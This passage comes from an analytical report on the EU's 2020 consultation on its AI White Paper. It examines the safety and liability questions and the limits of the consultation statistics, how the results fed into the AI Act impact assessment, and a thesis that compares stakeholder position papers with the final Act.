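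The 62% is therefore the share of people who found a combination acceptable. Some of them also chose other options, so they did not necessarily prefer it to everything else. The figure may also leave out people who wanted both kinds of check but ticked a separate box for each.

A more serious problem is that "a combination" does not specify who does the check before sale, which was the main point of dispute. AmCham EU supported self-assessment followed by market surveillance, and argued that ex-ante conformity assessment could hold back innovation and place a huge burden on business. The US Chamber of Commerce, in a position paper quoted by Renda and colleagues, predicted that smaller firms would avoid high-risk fields or launch their products outside the EU. EDRi wanted external, independent bodies to check compliance as far as possible, to avoid self-regulation. Eurosmart, although an industry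 body, also wanted outside checks, with accredited European laboratories testing high-risk systems repeatedly over their lifetime.

AmCham EU and EDRi both supported a combination, but they wanted very different systems. The shares of respondents who chose outside assessment (28%) and self-assessment (21%) are more informative about that dispute, although some may have ticked both.

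## The questions on safety and liability, and how the answers were used

The last section of the form was the most technical part of the consultation, and some of its questions were written for respondents who knew the existing law.

### Safety law and liability law

Product safety law is meant to prevent harm. It sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a product and lets authorities take dangerous products off the market. Liability law applies after harm has occurred, and covers who must pay compensation and what the victim must prove to get it. A maker of robot lawnmowers, for example, must assess the risks of the blades and guard against them. If a mower still injures a child, the parents' claim for compensation comes under liability law.

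In 2020 the EU had a large body of safety law, including a general directive on consumer products and specific rules for machinery, medical devices and cars, but it had much less law on liability. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 was the only EU measure that harmonised part of national liability law, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act, the law that followed the White Paper.

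The Directive made producers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim did not have to prove that the producer had been careless, but still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Claims against other parties, such as a hospital that operated a faulty device, generally came under national law. Most countries combined fault-based liability, where the victim had to prove carelessness, with strict liability in certain cases.

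### Four closed questions

The results below come from the Commission's summary report.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI risks should the law spell out further? | Cyber risks | 78% |
| | Personal security risks | 77% |
| | Mental health risks | 48% |
| | Loss of connectivity | 40% |
| Should safety law consider new risk assessments for products that change? | Yes | 70% |
| Should the EU amend the Product Liability Directive for certain AI applications? | Yes | 60.7% |
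| Should national liability rules change for AI? | Yes, for all AI applications | 47% |
| | Yes, for specific applications | 16% |

The shares for the four risks add up to 243%, so respondents could tick several, and on average they ticked 2.4. The form had no "No opinion" box and no box for people who thought that none of the risks needed spelling out. People with that view could only leave the question blank, which excluded them from the percentages. The shares are therefore a better guide to how respondents ranked the four risks than to how many wanted a change in the law.

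The form gave no examples of the risks, though some were unclear without them. Loss of connectivity is dangerous if a fire alarm relies on the internet to alert its owner, but a respondent thinking of a smart speaker would see it as only a nuisance. Other categories overlapped. A smart lock that a burglar can hack poses both a cyber risk and a personal security risk, which may help explain why those two shares are almost identical.

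The question about products that change dealt with a known weakness in EU safety law. As Godinho, Flores and Marques explained, the law concentrated on the risks present when a product goes on the market, but a software update or machine learning can alter the product later. The 70% agreed only that the law should "consider" new assessment procedures. The form did not define an important change, and it had no question about who should carry out the new assessment if another company had added the AI after the sale. Renda and colleagues found that, in the text box, 16 respondents wanted companies to repeat the assessment after a change and 13 wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "important changes".

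The Commission asked whether to amend the Product Liability Directive but not how, so consumer groups and manufacturers could again agree for different reasons. In the section on regulation, 91% of respondents had rated clear liability and safety rules important. Clear rules in general are easier to endorse than changes to a particular directive, which many of the citizens who replied had probably never read.

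The question on national rules was whether they should change "to better ensure proper compensation for damage and a fair allocation of liability". Few people oppose those aims, so the wording encouraged a yes. Altogether, 63% agreed. It is unclear whether they expected the EU to harmonise national laws or each country to amend its own.

Respondents were more willing to cover all AI in the section on safety and liability than in the section on regulation, where about 30% had rejected limiting new requirements to high-risk applications. The two positions are compatible because every company must pay to meet a compulsory requirement, while liability rules matter most to companies whose products cause damage. However, some position papers warned that stricter liability would raise everyone's insurance premiums.

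### Burden of proof, strict liability and insurance

The safety and liability report discusses the burden of proof, strict liability and insurance, but the questionnaire had no closed question on any of them. According to Godinho, Flores and Marques's summary of the report, the Commission leaned towards strict liability backed by insurance. In the closest question, in the section on regulation, respondents rated how important they found the concern that AI may make it harder for victims to obtain compensation.

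In their own contribution, Godinho, Flores and Marques proposed a legal presumption of fault against the AI developer, who could avoid paying by showing that it had taken proper care. Under strict liability, by contrast, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. Compulsory insurance would help ensure there was money to pay the victim under either rule.

Of the position papers that respondents submitted, 52 dealt with liability. Renda and colleagues counted eight in which respondents considered the existing rules probably sufficient, and at least six in which they were sceptical of strict liability because they thought it would discourage investment and innovation. Nearly all of these papers came from business associations and large companies. Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Renda and colleagues also report that "many more contributions" supported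 a risk-based approach in which parties other than the producer could also be liable, but they don't give a figure.

By April 2021, according to its impact assessment, the Commission was considering a reversed or lighter burden of proof, strict liability for operators of AI, and mandatory insurance for applications with a specific risk profile. The questionnaire had produced no figures on any of these three subjects.

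Parliament and the Council adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It expressly covers software, including AI, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the 1985 Directive continues to apply to products placed on the market up to that date. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive in September 2022, mainly to ease the burden of proof under national fault-based rules, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

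### The summary report and the final report

The Commission published its summary report on 17 July 2020, about a month after the consultation closed. According to a Commission statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it released the individual contributions the same day. The summary was mainly numerical, and the Commission promised an in-depth analysis before making a proposal.

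Sources disagree about when the final report came out. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, dates it to 17 July 2020. It probably took this date from the Commission's results page, which still has its original date but now offers a final report for download. Godinho, Flores and Marques write that the Commission presented the results in November 2020. Their dating is not fully reliable, because they also place the release of the individual contributions in November, which is four months too late.

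November is still a much more likely date for the final report than July. The Commission would have had no reason to issue a summary report and a final report on the same day while promising further analysis. On 8 December, Wahl described the July document as a first summary and expected a detailed analysis to follow. Wahl is more likely to have missed a report that was a few weeks old than one that had been public since July.

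### The analysis of the written answers

The Commission also paid for outside help with the 6,667 free-text answers and the position papers. For each of the 18 free-text questions, Renda and colleagues ranked the most prominent arguments and broke them down by type of respondent, in a spreadsheet that included the full answers.

Respondents used the free-text boxes to raise subjects that the Commission had left out. Asked which AI application worried them most, they most often named autonomous weapons (41 mentions), which fell outside the White Paper, followed by biometric identification (34) and critical infrastructure (28). In the first text box, twenty respondents stressed international cooperation or standards, which the grid above it had omitted. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 370 answers that an average question drew.

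Nineteen respondents asked for fundamental rights assessments, and 32, including car makers, asked for independent external checks. In both cases, the researchers noted a partly coordinated response by non-governmental organisations.

Analysts recorded each position paper as one row in a standard template. They answered set questions, such as whether the paper was broadly positive about the White Paper, extracted up to three main arguments and wrote a summary of no more than four sentences. Because of the three-argument limit, the study's figures are qualified with "at least". The analysts also checked every paper for its position on four fixed topics: the definition of AI, costs, institutions and the requirements for high-risk AI. The three-argument limit did not apply to these topics, but the figures are still minimums because the analysts recorded only explicit statements.

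The number of position papers varies between the sources because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 422 | Respondents who submitted position papers with the questionnaire |
| 462 | PDF files that respondents uploaded |
| 13 | Further papers that the Commission sent to the researchers in the week before their deadline |
| 408 | Papers that the researchers analysed |
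| Over 450 | Position papers according to the summary report |

The 422 respondents and the 13 extra papers make 435 possible contributions, of which the researchers analysed 408. They left out duplicates, copies of the questionnaire, flyers and academic articles unrelated to the White Paper. Papers that arrived after the deadline went into the raw data but not into the totals.

The Commission's figure of over 450 position papers probably includes some that arrived without a questionnaire. According to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), the total of over 1,250 replies included such standalone papers. Subtracting the 1,215 completed questionnaires from that total leaves more than 35 standalone papers, and adding these to the 422 gives more than 457. The 462 files would also fit "over 450", but many of them were not position papers.

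Three of the four fixed topics had no closed question on the form. At least 37 papers called the Commission's definition of AI too broad, 27 called it too narrow, and 11 agreed with it. Most of those that called it too broad came from businesses. On institutions, 24 papers called for an EU agency for AI, 15 called for a less formal committee or board, and 14 opposed any new body. Renda and colleagues describe supporters of a new EU institution as a majority of those who addressed the subject, but the first two groups add up to 39 of 94 papers, or 41%.

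Only 46 papers mentioned compliance costs in general, fewer than might be expected given how many businesses replied. The researchers still used the consultation in their own cost estimates, listing respondents' objections to the proposed requirements. On training data, for example, some respondents pointed out that developers may need personal data to prevent discrimination, but that data protection law often stops them from collecting it. The researchers estimated that the training data requirement would cost €2,763 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

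### The impact assessment for the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and published the impact assessment with it. In the introduction, the Commission cites the consultation as a reason to legislate, alongside a mandate from the European Council, where heads of government meet, and a request from the European Parliament. It says the results "supported" a legal framework. This is broadly fair, since only 3% of respondents had called existing law fully sufficient, but fewer than half (42%) had specifically chosen new legislation.

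The Commission also presents the consultation as one step in two years of preparation. It first lists the work of a 52-member expert group, whose draft ethics guidelines drew more than 500 submissions, and a trial of the group's checklist by over 350 organisations. It then lists the consultation comments from "more than 1250 stakeholders".

According to the Commission, the comments on the White Paper led to an inception impact assessment, a short outline of the problem and possible responses. Wahl reports that the outline contained four options, ranging from soft law to binding requirements. The Commission published it in late July 2020, within six weeks of the consultation's closing date, and received more than 130 comments on it. The Commission therefore had a first list of options before the detailed analysis of the written answers was available.

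The full impact assessment compares five options:

- a voluntary labelling scheme
- separate rules for particular sectors or problems
- mandatory requirements for high-risk applications
- the same requirements, with codes of conduct for other systems
- mandatory requirements for all AI

The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and codes of conduct for the rest. The questionnaire had asked about labels and about limiting requirements to high-risk applications, but not about sector-by-sector legislation or codes of conduct. The choice matches the view of the 42.5% who wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk applications, the largest group on that question. It fits the answers on labelling less well, because half of respondents thought a voluntary label would be useful. The position papers gave the Commission more reason to be cautious about labels, since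 sceptics outnumbered supporters there.

### Comparing the position papers with the final Act

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis in public administration at Leiden University, compares the position papers of 2020 with the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Lake started with 440 papers and kept 326 after removing those that were too short or not in English.

A program then searched each sentence for words that Lake had linked to themes, such as "dignity" for fundamental rights. The results gave each paper a profile of themes, and a clustering method sorted papers with similar profiles into six groups: technical governance, rights, innovation and competitiveness, industry, medical and sectoral safety, and a mixed group. Papers from business and civil society could fall into the same group. Non-governmental organisations supplied 43.5% of the papers in the rights group, and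 business organisations supplied 14.5%.

Lake applied the same word rules to the White Paper and the final Act. The theme of governance and regulation grew by far the most between the two, while innovation, liability and safety declined. All six groups resembled the Act less than the White Paper, which is unsurprising because they had been writing about the White Paper. The fall in resemblance was smallest for the technical governance group and largest for the industry and innovation groups.

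Lake explains this as "institutional filtering", meaning that lawmakers can more easily adopt a demand that already looks like an enforceable rule, such as a duty to certify a system, than a broad ethical or economic goal. Lake does not claim that the papers caused the content of the Act, and suggests interviewing officials and negotiators to investigate whether the papers had that effect.

The explanation is plausible, but the word counts are weak evidence for it. "Regulation" counts towards the governance theme, and the AI Act, itself a Regulation, uses the phrase "this Regulation" throughout. Some of the growth in that theme, possibly much of it, may come from standard legal drafting. The program also counted words out of context. In one of Lake's own examples, it counted a reference to the Catalan Competition Authority as a belief about markets.

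Liability does not fit the explanation well either. Rules about who pays for damage are easy to write as enforceable law, so by that explanation the theme should have survived. It very probably shrank because the Commission had decided to deal with liability in separate legislation.

It is also unclear how much of each paper the profiles reflect. Lake writes that the program classified about 9% of sentences on average, but an appendix table implies that it classified about half in a typical paper. Because Lake compared only the White Paper and the final Act, the results cannot separate the changes the Commission made after the consultation from those Parliament and the Council made over the following three years.
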